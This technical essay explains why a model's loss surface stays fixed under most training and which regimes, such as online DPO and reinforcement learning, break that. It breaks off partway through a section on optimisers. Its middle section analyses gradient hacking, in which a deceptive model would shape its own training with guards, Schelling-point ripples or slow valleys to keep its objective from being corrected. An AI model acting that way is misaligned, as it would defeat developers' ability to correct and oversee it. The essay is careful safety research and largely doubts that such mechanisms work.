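# Why a model cannot reshape the loss surface it is trained on, and which kinds of training are exceptions

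## What a loss surface is and what keeps it fixed

A loss surface (or loss landscape) is the function that assigns a loss, a measure of error, to every setting of a model's parameters. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts to find a setting with low loss. For a model with two parameters, the surface can be drawn as terrain in which each position is a setting of the parameters, the altitude is the loss, and training is a walk downhill.

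AI safety researchers have asked whether a model could influence its own training by reshaping the loss surface. In several of the most common kinds of training it cannot, almost by definition, because the data and the measure of error determine the whole surface before the first step. Other kinds, including reinforcement learning, are different because the model's behaviour affects the data. To tell them apart, we need to know exactly what a loss surface depends on, which a very small model is enough to show.

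### Parameters, data and loss

Take a network with one input, x, and two parameters, a and b, that simply multiplies the three together: f(x) = abx. Training data consist of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the output the network ought to give. One example will do here, with input x = 1 and target y = 1. A scoring rule, or per-example loss, turns the gap between output and target into a number. Squared error is a common choice, often with a factor of one half that tidies the algebra. On the input 1 the network outputs ab, so the loss is

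L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

With more examples, the loss is the average over all of them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ (theta) stands for all the parameters at once, f_θ for the network with those parameters, ℓ for the scoring rule and n for the number of examples. One complete setting of θ is a point in parameter space. The toy network's parameter space is a plane. For the larger of the two base language models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, it has about 32 billion dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the definition is the same.

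Here are a few heights on the toy surface.

| Point (a, b) | Output ab | Loss L(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1.9, 0.8) | 1.52 | about 0.135 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 |

Anyone can extend this table to any point they like without training anything. The calculation never refers to where training has got to.

### A step downhill

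The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. In the example, the slope for a is (ab − 1)b and the slope for b is (ab − 1)a. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, multiplies each slope by a small number called the step size and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter.

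Training starts at (2, 1), where the network outputs 2, the target is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The slopes there are 1 for a and 2 for b. A step of size 0.1 takes a from 2 to 1.9 and b from 1 to 0.8. The output is now 1.52 and the loss about 0.135. A second step leads to roughly (1.86, 0.70), with a loss of about 0.046.

The first training step changes none of the losses in the table. The loss is still 0 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, −1), and 0.5 at (2, 1), the point the network has just left. The step changes only which row describes the network. A bad step shows this more clearly than a good one. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the network would have moved from (2, 1) to (1, −1), and its loss would have risen fourfold to 2, which was already the loss at (1, −1) before the step.

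Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, start with this same two-parameter loss and work out its whole shape. Both slopes are zero at the origin and at every point where ab = 1, and nowhere else. Points where the gradient is zero are called stationary points, and gradient descent that lands exactly on one stays there. There are three kinds of stationary point. At a local minimum, no nearby point has a lower loss; at a local maximum, none has a higher one; at a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A "local optimum" is a point that no small change of the parameters improves, so for a loss it is a local minimum.

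The points with ab = 1 form a curve with two branches, one where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve and cannot be negative, so every point on it is a global minimum. The origin is a saddle. Moving from there to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.490, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.510. Along either axis, the loss stays at 0.5.

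Lejay and colleagues also show that, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent on this surface keeps a² − b² constant. This quantity equals 3 at (2, 1), so a path starting there must end where a² − b² = 3 meets the positive branch of ab = 1, at about (1.82, 0.55). One can calculate this endpoint by hand before training starts, which would be impossible if the surface changed during training.

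Real networks have far messier surfaces. For linear networks, which only multiply and add, classical results show that under squared error every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) restates these results and adds that they do not generally carry over to nonlinear networks, where researchers have proved that local minima worse than the global one can exist. According to an older argument borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, saddles are plentiful and poor local minima exponentially rare in very high dimensions, but Huang and Deng caution that nobody has verified its assumptions for practical architectures. The full shape of a large model's surface is therefore unknown, but this does not affect whether the surface is fixed. If a network gets stuck in a poor local minimum, that is not evidence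 that the network created the minimum.

### The argument, stated exactly

A loss surface is a function L from parameter space to the real numbers. Four ingredients determine it:

- the input data, including how much each input counts in the average
- the targets
- the scoring rule
- the parameter space, together with the architecture that turns each point of it into a working network

Given these, L has a definite value at every θ. A training step replaces the current point θₜ with

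θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient. The step changes the argument at which L is evaluated. It alters none of the four ingredients, and so it leaves L as it was. Squaring 3 after squaring 2 does not change what squaring is.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) write the loss as Lᵣ(θ; D), where D is the data, which they state is fixed, and r is the number of neurons in the hidden layer. In this expression, gradient descent changes only θ, the network's parameters.

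The parameters determine which gradient applies at each step, but they don't change the surface. The gradient at (2, 1) differs from the gradient at (1, −1), and a network that starts exactly at the origin never moves. These slopes are as much a part of the surface as the heights are, and both were fixed in advance. Plotting the loss against b alone, with a held constant, gives a different curve for each value of a because each curve is a different slice through the same fixed surface.

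The argument is in a sense trivial, since it follows from what the word "function" means. But whether a given training run uses one function L from start to finish depends on how engineers have set up the run, and this has to be checked ingredient by ingredient.

### Four conditions

**Input data.** The inputs, and the weight each has in the average, must not depend on the point training has reached. If the toy network's input were 2 instead of 1, the loss would be ½(2ab − 1)², the minima would lie along ab = ½, and the old minimum at (1, 1) would have a loss of 0.5. The order of the examples does not change the surface. Training normally estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, which makes the steps noisy without altering the average. Huang and Deng warn against taking the comparison with a physical energy function too strictly, because a loss landscape depends on its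 data and typically shifts when the training protocol changes.

**Targets.** Changing the target to 2 makes the loss ½(ab − 2)², so (2, 1), formerly at a height of 0.5, becomes a global minimum. If someone reset the target at every step to the network's latest output, the measured loss would be zero wherever the network was, and there would be no slope to descend.

**Scoring rule.** Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Adding 0.05(a² + b²) to the toy loss replaces the whole curve of minima with two points, near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). A penalty that stays the same throughout training is part of the scoring rule, and the surface that includes it is fixed. A rule that someone keeps revising during the run in response to the model's outputs does not meet the condition.

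**Parameter space.** The toy model can be written with different numbers of parameters without changing what it can compute. With a single parameter, f(x) = cx, the loss is ½(c − 1)², a bowl with one minimum and no saddle. Splitting c into a product of two parameters gives the curve of minima and the saddle. Splitting it into three gives ½(abc − 1)², and the surface near the origin changes again. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that, in general, the surface at the origin curves downward in some direction with two layers but has zero curvature in every direction with three or more. In the toy model, setting every parameter to 0.1 instead of 0 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.490 with two parameters but only to 0.499 with three. The surfaces differ even though all three networks can multiply their input by any number, and the data and scoring rule are the same.

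Widening a layer can have a similar effect. Martinelli and colleagues discuss a known construction that copies a hidden neuron and splits its outgoing weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function as the old one and has the same loss, but the old local minimum typically becomes a line of saddles, from which stalled training can continue. In their tests on small networks without bias terms (the constants a neuron normally adds to its input), however, between 10 and 30 per cent of runs settled on stretches of such lines that were still local minima.

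Adapters fall under this condition too. These are small sets of extra weights that engineers attach to a finished model and train while the original weights stay frozen. The new weights are new coordinates, and the loss over them is a new surface. Usually a person makes the change between training runs, but some algorithms grow a network as they train it, and each addition creates another surface. Gradient descent by itself only changes the values of existing weights.

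### Ordinary training that meets them

Much of the training of current language models meets all four conditions, at least within each stage. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage.

The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The text supplies both the inputs and the targets, and the scoring rule penalises the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. Ettinger and colleagues trained on a stored mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model went through it once, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on a mix that included long documents. Each dataset defines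 its own surface, so engineers changed the surface when they moved the model from one stage to the next. A web corpus may well contain text that earlier models wrote, but this condition still holds as long as the corpus stays the same during the run.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts with stored answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of its reasoning model, the Olmo team collected about 2.27 million examples and went through them twice. Other models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written many of the answers beforehand. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran four learning rates (step sizes) in parallel, which amounts to following four paths across one fixed surface. The final fine-tuned checkpoint was a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. That average is another point in the same parameter space,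 and its loss on the training set was already determined before the team computed it.

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) write the loss as the token-by-token discrepancy between student and teacher, averaged over prompts from a fixed distribution and over answers to those prompts. They trained a teacher for each task and then froze it. When the teacher also writes the answers, the student's parameters θ affect the loss only through the student's probabilities, so the surface is fixed. This holds even if the teacher writes new answers for every batch, because the answers all come from the same distribution and the loss is an average over that distribution. The condition on data requires only a fixed distribution, and a stored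 list is the simplest way to get one. When the student writes the answers, θ also affects which texts the loss is averaged over, so the condition fails.

The last case is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the loss for one pair as

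−log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it. β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reference is usually a copy of the model from the start of this stage. In that case both ratios start at 1, both logarithms at 0, and the loss on every pair at −log ½, about 0.693. Training lowers the loss by raising the model's probability for chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference. If the pairs are stored and the reference is frozen, every π_ref term is a constant that can be computed once. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, therefore classes DPO as a supervised objective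 with a frozen reference. The Olmo team used 200,000 prompts for this stage of its reasoning model, with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

However, the same method can have a fixed surface or a changing one, depending on how it is run. Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO in several versions that differed in how often the current model wrote new answers to train on. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began, so the surface was fixed even though the model was learning from its own earlier text. The other versions had no single fixed surface, because they refreshed the answers every 100, 10 or 5 steps, or at every step, and some also updated the reference model.

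They also worked better than offline DPO. On the Math500 benchmark, the starting model scored 47.4 per cent, offline DPO 53.7 and the version with a refresh every 100 steps 58.9. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO had a win rate of 53.2 per cent and the fully online version 83.1. These results give engineers a practical reason to give up the fixed surface, though perhaps not everywhere. In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, the best average accuracy was 73 per cent with teacher-written answers and 72 with student-written ones. The Olmo team took roughly 56 days to train its original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 47 of those went to pretraining and the two shorter stages after it, all on stored text. The four conditions no longer hold in the final stage, reinforcement learning, because the model generated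 new answers as it trained.

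## The claim that a model can create its own local optima

The idea that a model could reshape its own loss surface comes from a debate about gradient hacking, a hypothesised process in which a model steers its own updates through its behaviour during training. Most of the debate took place between 2019 and 2023 on two linked forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It began with a fairly modest claim about a "ridge" and moved on to a bolder one about new local optima. Both claims are about the shape of a function, so a small example is enough to test them.

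### From a ridge to an optimum

Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) expanded on a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he co-wrote about mesa-optimizers. These are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one the loss measures. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer performs well in training only to protect its own objective from correction. Gradient descent might change that objective anyway, so the model would have a reason to interfere with its updates.

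Hubinger was considering developers who could inspect a model only once, at the end of training. A deceptive model that knew this might steer training towards a successor that behaved just as badly after release but no longer contained any detectable reasoning about deception. He proposed inspecting models throughout training instead. He argued that, because gradient descent is a local method, a model trying to steer training "just has to create a ridge in the loss landscape" and need not change the global minima or even the local ones.

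Hubinger's example was a model that checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it doesn't. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would leave the objective alone. He granted that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the model ever did fail because of it, so the method depends on that failure never happening.

Let one parameter, m, stand for the objective, and suppose the model currently has m = 0 while the data favour m = 1. Hubinger's check is supposed to make the loss higher on both sides of 0. On a continuous surface, there must then be a local minimum between the two higher points, so with a single parameter, creating the ridge also creates a local optimum. With more parameters, a ridge doesn't necessarily create a local minimum, because the loss must be higher in every direction around the minimum. If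 the ridge has a gap, it only diverts the path of training.

Adam Shimi, who was working with Hubinger to search for experimental evidence, later reviewed the post. He thought its fundamental insight, which is easy to miss, was that a model can influence the loss surface and therefore the gradient. But he doubted that a model could protect its objective indefinitely, because each update might slightly weaken the protective mechanism. The model would seem to need some kind of self-correction.

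The phrase about new optima comes from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022). Ngo accepted that a model might be able to steer its training to some extent. He thought his main disagreement with Hubinger was over whether a model "can create new local optima by gradient hacking". He doubted it, arguing that local optima are rare in surfaces with so many dimensions.

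### Why a cliff does not hold a model in place

The simplest objection to Hubinger's check needs only the definition of a slope. If the slope of the loss at the current value of m is g, then a small increase h changes the loss by about gh, and an equal decrease changes it by about −gh, so a differentiable loss cannot rise to first order on both sides of a point. At a smooth local minimum, the slope is zero and the loss rises only at second order, in proportion to h².

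Suppose the data contribute (m − 1)² to the loss. At m = 0 the slope is −2, and moving to m = 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Now add a check that causes a disastrous failure once m passes 0.3. The slope at 0 is still −2, because it depends only on the loss near 0, so training still moves m towards 0.3. To stop the first step, the check would have to penalise even the smallest movement in either direction. The loss surface would then need a V-shaped corner at 0, which a differentiable function cannot have. In November 2022 Hubinger said by email that he no longer endorsed the example.

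The objection is incomplete, though, because real networks have corners. Many use rectified linear units, which have a corner at zero because they output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The loss (m − 1)² + 3|m| has its minimum at m = 0, since the penalty's slope of 3 outweighs the data's slope of 2. This point is still a minimum if an adjustable strength w, starting at 3, replaces the 3. At m = 0 the penalty is zero whatever the value of w, so gradient descent does not change w. With finite steps, however, m jitters around zero instead of resting on it. Whenever m is not zero, the penalty is positive, and gradient descent reduces w a little.

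In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), Ngo examined three ways a model might resist a change that improves its score.

The first is Hubinger's sharp threshold. Ngo expected training to approach the threshold, cross it, bounce back and cross again until something else changed. Whether it bounces back depends on the shape of the loss past the threshold. If failure is equally bad everywhere there, the data alone still determines the slope, and m keeps moving towards 1. A commenter added that training could also move sideways along the threshold, as a ball that rolls into a wall can roll along it. Ngo had allowed for this, and thought the most likely sideways changes were a weaker commitment to failing and a weaker ability to notice that the trait had changed.

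The second strategy is to fail a little more as the trait moves further. Training then does settle, at the trait value where the penalty for more failure balances the benefit of more change. But the model keeps failing in small ways for as long as it stays there.

The third strategy is to fail badly with a probability that grows as the trait changes. Ngo was thinking of reinforcement learning, where the algorithm uses only the rewards the model receives, so the strategy has no effect on training until the first failure. On a fixed surface, failing on a growing share of the examples raises the average loss smoothly, which makes this the same as the second strategy.

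So on a smooth surface, only gradual failure gives training a place to stop, and that failure has to raise the loss there. A smooth penalty that is never negative has zero slope wherever it equals zero, so it can offset the slope from the data only where it is above zero, which means that the model is already performing worse than it could. Ngo concluded that this seems to rule out a threat that never has to be carried out. Because the penalty is already raising the loss, gradient descent can also lower the loss by weakening the penalty.

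### The full surface and its slices

One part of a model can shape the loss landscape for another part only in the sense that it determines which slice of the full surface the other part is on. A slice, sometimes called a partial loss landscape, gives the loss as some parameters vary while the others stay fixed. Suppose some parameters form a mechanism that penalizes changes to the rest of the model. Their values determine the slice for the rest of the model, so when training changes those values, it moves the model to another slice of the same full surface.

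Two parameters are enough to show the difference:

L(m, u) = (m − 1)² + u²m²

As before, m is a trait that the data pull towards 1. The second term, the guard, penalizes moving m away from 0, and u is the strength of that penalty.

With u held at 10, the slope of the loss with respect to m is 2(m − 1) + 2u²m, which is zero at m = 1/(1 + u²), or about 0.01. The loss there is about 0.99. Moving m to 0.1 raises the loss to 1.81, and moving it back to 0 raises it to 1. Anyone who looked only at this slice would say that the guard had created a local minimum and that the model was stuck in it.

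That point is not stationary on the full surface. The slope for u is 2um², which is zero only if u = 0 or m = 0. At m = 0, the slope for m is −2, whatever the value of u. The only stationary point is therefore at m = 1 and u = 0, where the loss is 0. Lowering u from 10 to 9 at the supposed trap, without changing m, reduces the loss slightly, from about 0.990 to 0.988.

How long does it take to get out? In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The trait adjusts much faster than the guard when u is large, so assume that m stays at the lowest point of its current slice. Then u falls at a rate of 2u/(1 + u²)², and the time it takes to go from u₀ down to u₁ is

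T = ½ [ ln(u₀/u₁) + (u₀² − u₁²) + ¼(u₀⁴ − u₁⁴) ]

| Guard strength u | Lowest point of the slice, m | Loss there | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 1,210 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1,297 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1,301 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1,302 |

The guard takes about 1,300 time units to weaken from 10 to 1, and about 1.8 to weaken from 1 to 0.1. The apparent trap is a long valley whose floor slopes down very gently. The fourth-power term dominates when the guard is strong, so doubling its initial strength to 20 multiplies the wait by nearly 16. A bigger step size can't shorten the wait much, because the valley is steep in the m direction and steps above about 0.01 would make training unstable there. The 1,300 time units amount to 260,000 steps at a step size of 0.005.

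A run that stopped after 1,000 time units would end with m at about 0.02 and a loss of about 0.98. The loss curve would have been almost flat from the start, so an engineer could easily mistake the valley for a minimum. The valley can therefore be harmful even though it isn't a true optimum.

The example also shows that a common argument against gradient hacking correctly predicts the direction in which a guard will change, but not how long the change will take. The argument is that gradient descent updates everything at once. When a guard makes the output worse, descent adjusts the guard's own workings, its inputs, its connections to whatever it disturbs, and the later parts that carry the disturbance to the output. Descent has no memory, so a model can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. Descent keeps changing the guard as long as small changes to the guard affect the loss,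 which is why u falls in the example. But each parameter changes in proportion to its own slope, and the slope for u is only about 0.002 at the start, so u falls slowly at first.

Hubinger answered Ngo differently. According to Ngo, Hubinger was mainly worried about deceptive models that already have an almost perfect loss. The data would then not push the model to change the protected trait, and the model would only have to resist random drift and training's general bias towards some solutions. Hubinger thought gradual failure would work in that case.

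The toy surface supports his point about drift. Without the data term, only u²m² is left, so m = 0 with u = 10 is a global minimum, where the guard adds nothing to the loss and the slope for u is zero. If noise kept m at a typical distance of 0.01 from zero, the guard would take about 11,500 time units to weaken tenfold. Ngo replied that the case seemed of little relevance, since advanced systems will train on tasks too complex for a perfect score, and developers can always set harder ones. His reply depends on whether harder tasks produce a gradient on the trait in question, because a loss can be far from perfect without depending on that trait.

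A commenter suggested protecting a guard differently, by using two. If either can make the network fail on its own, weakening just one changes nothing, so the slope for each should be close to zero. Leo Gao, who had tried to build a gradient hacker by hand, answered with the chain rule in the comments on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021). Let C(f₁, f₂) be the combined effect of two identical mechanisms with outputs f₁ and f₂. If both slopes of C are zero whenever the outputs are equal, then C(x, x) has zero slope at every x and must be constant. Two guards that were protected at every setting would therefore have the same combined effect at every setting.

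The commenter objected that the scheme needs no special component to combine the two outputs. The proof doesn't depend on one, because C can be the loss as a function of the two outputs. However, the proof doesn't rule out protection at isolated settings. Suppose the damage is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), where the outputs f₁ and f₂ are between 0 and 1. When both outputs equal 1, lowering either alone doesn't change the damage, so both slopes are zero. But the network is already failing completely at that setting. At any lower shared setting, both slopes are positive, and gradient descent lowers both outputs.

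### Guards that do useful work

The guard in the toy example only causes harm, which makes it easy to remove. Gradient hacking is more plausible if the guard relies on the same machinery that makes the model good at its task. A capable model might work out, each time it runs, that interfering with its training would serve its objective. There would then be no separate guard to delete, and damaging the reasoning behind the interference would damage everything else that uses that reasoning.

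A third term can represent this useful work:

L(m, u) = (m − 1)² + u²m² + 0.005(u − 10)²

The task itself now favours u = 10, so weakening the guard raises the loss. This surface has a true local minimum near m = 0.010 and u = 9.79, with a loss of about 0.99, and a better one near m = 0.998 and u = 0.05, with a loss of about 0.50. Training that starts at the first minimum never leaves it, and the trait keeps almost exactly its original value.

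So a fixed surface can contain a trap of the kind Hubinger described, but the model did not make it.

The strength of the connection between the guard and the damage can also be made adjustable, by changing the middle term to s²u²m² with s starting at 1. At the old minimum the slope for s is about 0.02, so the point is no longer stationary. Gradient descent can leave u near 10, where it is useful, and weaken the connection by reducing s instead. The penalty's effective strength, su, falls from 9.79 to 1 in about 12 time units, and the only stationary point left on the surface has a loss of zero. Here one extra parameter was enough to remove the local minimum, and a large model has billions of parameters.

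A guard must be hard to remove, and it must also raise the loss at neighbouring points. But a model with parameters θ directly determines the loss only at θ. The gradient depends on how the loss changes towards nearby points, and each of those points is a slightly different model. For m = 0 to be a local optimum, the model at m = 0.01 would have to perform worse so that training sent it back to 0. But that model has a slightly different objective, and if it acted on that objective, it would have no reason to perform worse in order to restore m = 0. Storing a rule such as "keep m at 0" in the parameters does not help, because gradient descent can change the stored rule along with m.

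The most ingenious argument for artificial minima is an attempt to get around this difficulty using Schelling points. These are named after the economist Thomas Schelling and are choices that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to pick them too. Suppose all the nearby versions of a model could work out the same closely spaced grid of values for m, and each performed slightly worse the further it was from the nearest grid value. Each version would compromise its own objective only slightly, because a grid value would always be close to it. The loss surface would then have ripples, with a local minimum in each.

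Even small ripples can create local minima. Adding A sin²(πm/d) to the data term (m − 1)² produces ripples of height A, where d is the grid spacing. Their steepest slope is πA/d. With a spacing of 0.01, this exceeds the data term's slope of 2 at m = 0 for any height above about 0.0064. Ripples of height 0.01, one hundredth of the loss at m = 0, produce a local minimum near every grid value from 0 to 1. The spacing cannot be too small, because large or noisy training steps would then cross the ripples.

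This claim is sound for one parameter, but the main objection concerns all the others. The model calculates where the grid is using its parameters, so some change to them will probably shift the grid. The ripples can be written as A sin²(π(m − c)/d), where c is the position of the grid. If m and c increase together, the ripple term stays the same and the data term falls, so the only minima left are those at m = 1. If m and c are equally easy to change, training isn't slow either, since m moves towards 1 at about half the speed it would have without ripples.

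A point is not a local minimum if the loss falls in even one direction from it, so it is not enough for a defender to reply that no single parameter in a real network moves the grid so neatly. The model would also need accurate knowledge of its current objective to place itself on the grid, and gradient descent could degrade that knowledge. Finally, the model would have to settle how badly to perform. Versions whose objective is closer to the one in the loss have less reason to perform badly, and a version that shares that objective has none.

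These objections make artificial minima seem unlikely in large models but do not rule them out. Ngo's point about high dimensions is an intuition, the physics argument that might support it is unverified, and some nonlinear networks have poor local minima.

### What a fixed surface leaves open

The loss surface exists before training starts and the model comes later, so the model cannot affect the surface. It does not follow that gradient hacking is impossible, and a well-known puzzle in decision theory shows why.

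In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000. The opaque one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The person's choice can't change the contents, which are already fixed. Yet people who take only the opaque box almost always find the million there, because the prediction and the choice both depend on how the person reasons. Some decision theorists call this relation subjunctive dependence.

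The height of a loss surface at θ has always been the loss that the network at θ would get, including the effects of any reasoning the network would do about its own training. If all of a network's neighbours would do worse because of such reasoning, that point was already a local minimum before training began. Ngo's 2022 post makes the same point by comparison with human choice. We say that people choose their actions even if the laws of physics determined those actions in advance, and in that sense a model can "choose" a surface that never changes.

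Whether to use the word "choose" is partly a matter of taste. Someone assessing a training run would do better to ask whether the fixed loss surface contains a local optimum of this kind, and whether training reaches it, than to ask whether the model can create one.

If the answer to both is yes, the case is known as convergent gradient hacking. Training settles in a local minimum of the ordinary loss that also serves the model's own objective. A loss surface might have one minimum where the model always behaves well and the loss is 0, and another where it does something dangerous one per cent of the time and the loss is 0.1. A run that ended in the second would be an example. Reaching a global minimum would not guarantee safety either. A network that reads handwritten digits perfectly could behave very differently on an input containing the factors of an enormous number. If no training example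 contains those factors, the loss is the same with or without this behaviour.

In nonconvergent gradient hacking, training does not reach a minimum. This could happen because the optimiser is imperfect or because the run ends too early. The original toy valley is an example if the engineers stop while u is still large. Developers often stop training large models before they converge because that makes better use of the available computing power, so slow regions may matter more in practice than true minima.

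The remaining possibility is nonstationary gradient hacking, in which the loss changes during the run because the model affects the data. The model then comes much closer to literally reshaping the loss surface, as in reinforcement learning. Much of the confusion in the debate came from people having different cases in mind. People who say that gradient hacking must make a model worse at its task are thinking of a model held away from a minimum, while those who worry about models with almost perfect loss are thinking of one at a minimum.

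Steering does not always require a new optimum. Ngo thought steering was most plausible where a small push has large consequences, such as at a saddle. On the earlier surface ½(ab − 1)², a tiny displacement from the origin determines which of the two existing branches of minima the model ends up on.

Ngo saw a problem with how training would reach a protected point. When a model first starts to interfere, its parameters are still close to a region where it did not, so gradient descent can push it back. The model might avoid this by leaving itself messages that last from one episode to the next, but then its environment would change during training. It might also already be so capable that many nearby versions of it would make the same decision, though that route still faces the problem of the open directions described above.

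All practical attempts have failed so far, though none was large enough to settle the matter. One commenter on Hubinger's post had trained a network to misread handwritten 3s as 8s while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero, hoping the error would survive further training. Training on correct labels fixed it anyway, but the commenter admitted not trying very hard. Gao and his collaborators attempted a more complete design, with one part that did the task, another that pursued a different objective, and a mechanism that spoiled the output whenever the second part did badly. Gradients had to reach the second part without altering its objective or the spoiling mechanism, because training would otherwise shift the objective towards something trivially easy and disable the mechanism. They found neither a working example nor a proof that one is impossible.

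Work on tamper resistance gives stronger evidence. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* points out that researchers with full control over the data and the optimiser have searched directly for parameters that resist fine-tuning, and that several hundred steps of further training still remove the resistance. Such parameters would be harder to find for a model that could act only through its own computations, although better methods might yet find them.

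Hubinger himself became more sceptical. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he considered fine-tuning on data that engineers prepare in advance, drawing each example independently from the same distribution. He thought gradient hacking was likely to be "quite difficult" in this setting, because a model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own thinking would affect its loss and then arrange its thinking accordingly. He expected evaluations based on this kind of training to remain trustworthy until models were well beyond human ability. He made exceptions for models that can record commitments in an external database and models that can read and change their own weights.

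## What does change while the surface stays fixed

Even when all four conditions hold, the measured loss jumps from one step to the next, the surface seems to get steeper as training goes on, and two runs on the same data can end with quite different models. The surface stays fixed in each case, even though it may appear to move. The usual cause is a random number generator or the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes), not the model's behaviour.

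### Random draws

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual name for gradient descent on small random batches, or minibatches. Every minibatch has its own loss surface. Suppose the toy network f(x) = abx has two training examples, both with input 1, one with target 0 and the other with target 2. Their losses are ½(ab)² and ½(ab − 2)², and the average is

½(ab − 1)² + ½

which is the original toy surface raised by a half. With one example per minibatch, half of the batches at (2, 1) give slopes of 2 and 4 and the other half give slopes of zero. The averages are 1 and 2, as before. At (1, 1), a minimum of the average surface, the two examples pull the parameters in opposite directions with equal force, so training with a constant step size never comes to rest there.

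Each training step uses a newly sampled loss function, drawn from the same probability distribution. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the loss surface as the average of the sampled loss over that fixed distribution. A sampler that favoured examples the model currently gets wrong would not fit this definition, because its distribution would depend on the model's parameters, θ.

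Dropout adds another kind of randomness by switching off randomly chosen neurons at each step. In the toy network, it could set the middle value ax to zero half the time and double it the other half, which leaves its average unchanged. The output is then either 0 or 2ab, and the average loss is

½ · ½(0 − 1)² + ½ · ½(2ab − 1)² = ½(ab − 1)² + ½a²b²

Dropout changes the surface, here moving the minima from ab = 1 to ab = ½, but engineers make that change when they choose the dropout rate. The new surface stays fixed as long as they keep the rate constant.

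Data augmentation replaces each training image with a random variant, such as a cropped or mirrored copy. The loss surface is then an average over variants as well as images, and it stays fixed for the same reason, as long as the rule for making variants does not depend on the model.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation fits the definition of a loss surface less neatly. For each neuron, it subtracts the minibatch mean and divides by the minibatch standard deviation, so the output for one example depends on which other examples share its batch.

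Suppose the toy network normalises ax over batches of two, and a is positive. In any batch with two different inputs, the larger becomes +1 and the smaller −1. An example with input 1 therefore gets output −b if its partner is 3, and +b if its partner is −1. If b = 1 and the target is 1, the loss on this example is 2 in the first batch and 0 in the second, with the same parameters.

With batch normalisation, the loss surface is no longer an average of separate losses for individual examples. But the loss of a whole batch is still a definite function of θ, and averaging that function over all the batches the sampler might draw gives a fixed surface. This surface depends on the batch size, so moving from batches of two to batches of four produces a different one. Without batch normalisation, the same move would only make the gradient estimates less noisy.

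Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations, which the network uses after training, when it may have to process one input at a time. These averages lag behind the parameters, so a test loss measured during training can depend slightly on recent parameter values as well as the current ones. In the standard set-up, the training gradient does not depend on the running averages, so they do not affect the surface that training descends.

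### What the optimiser remembers

Language models usually train with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, write AdamW, SGD and SGD with momentum as special cases of one rule. Leaving out a term that shrinks the parameters, it is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − ηP⁻¹m

where g is the latest minibatch gradient, m is a running average of gradients called the momentum, and P rescales the step for each parameter. In plain SGD, β₁ is zero and P does nothing. Adam builds P from a running average of squared gradients, so that parameters whose gradients are always small still move at a reasonable speed.

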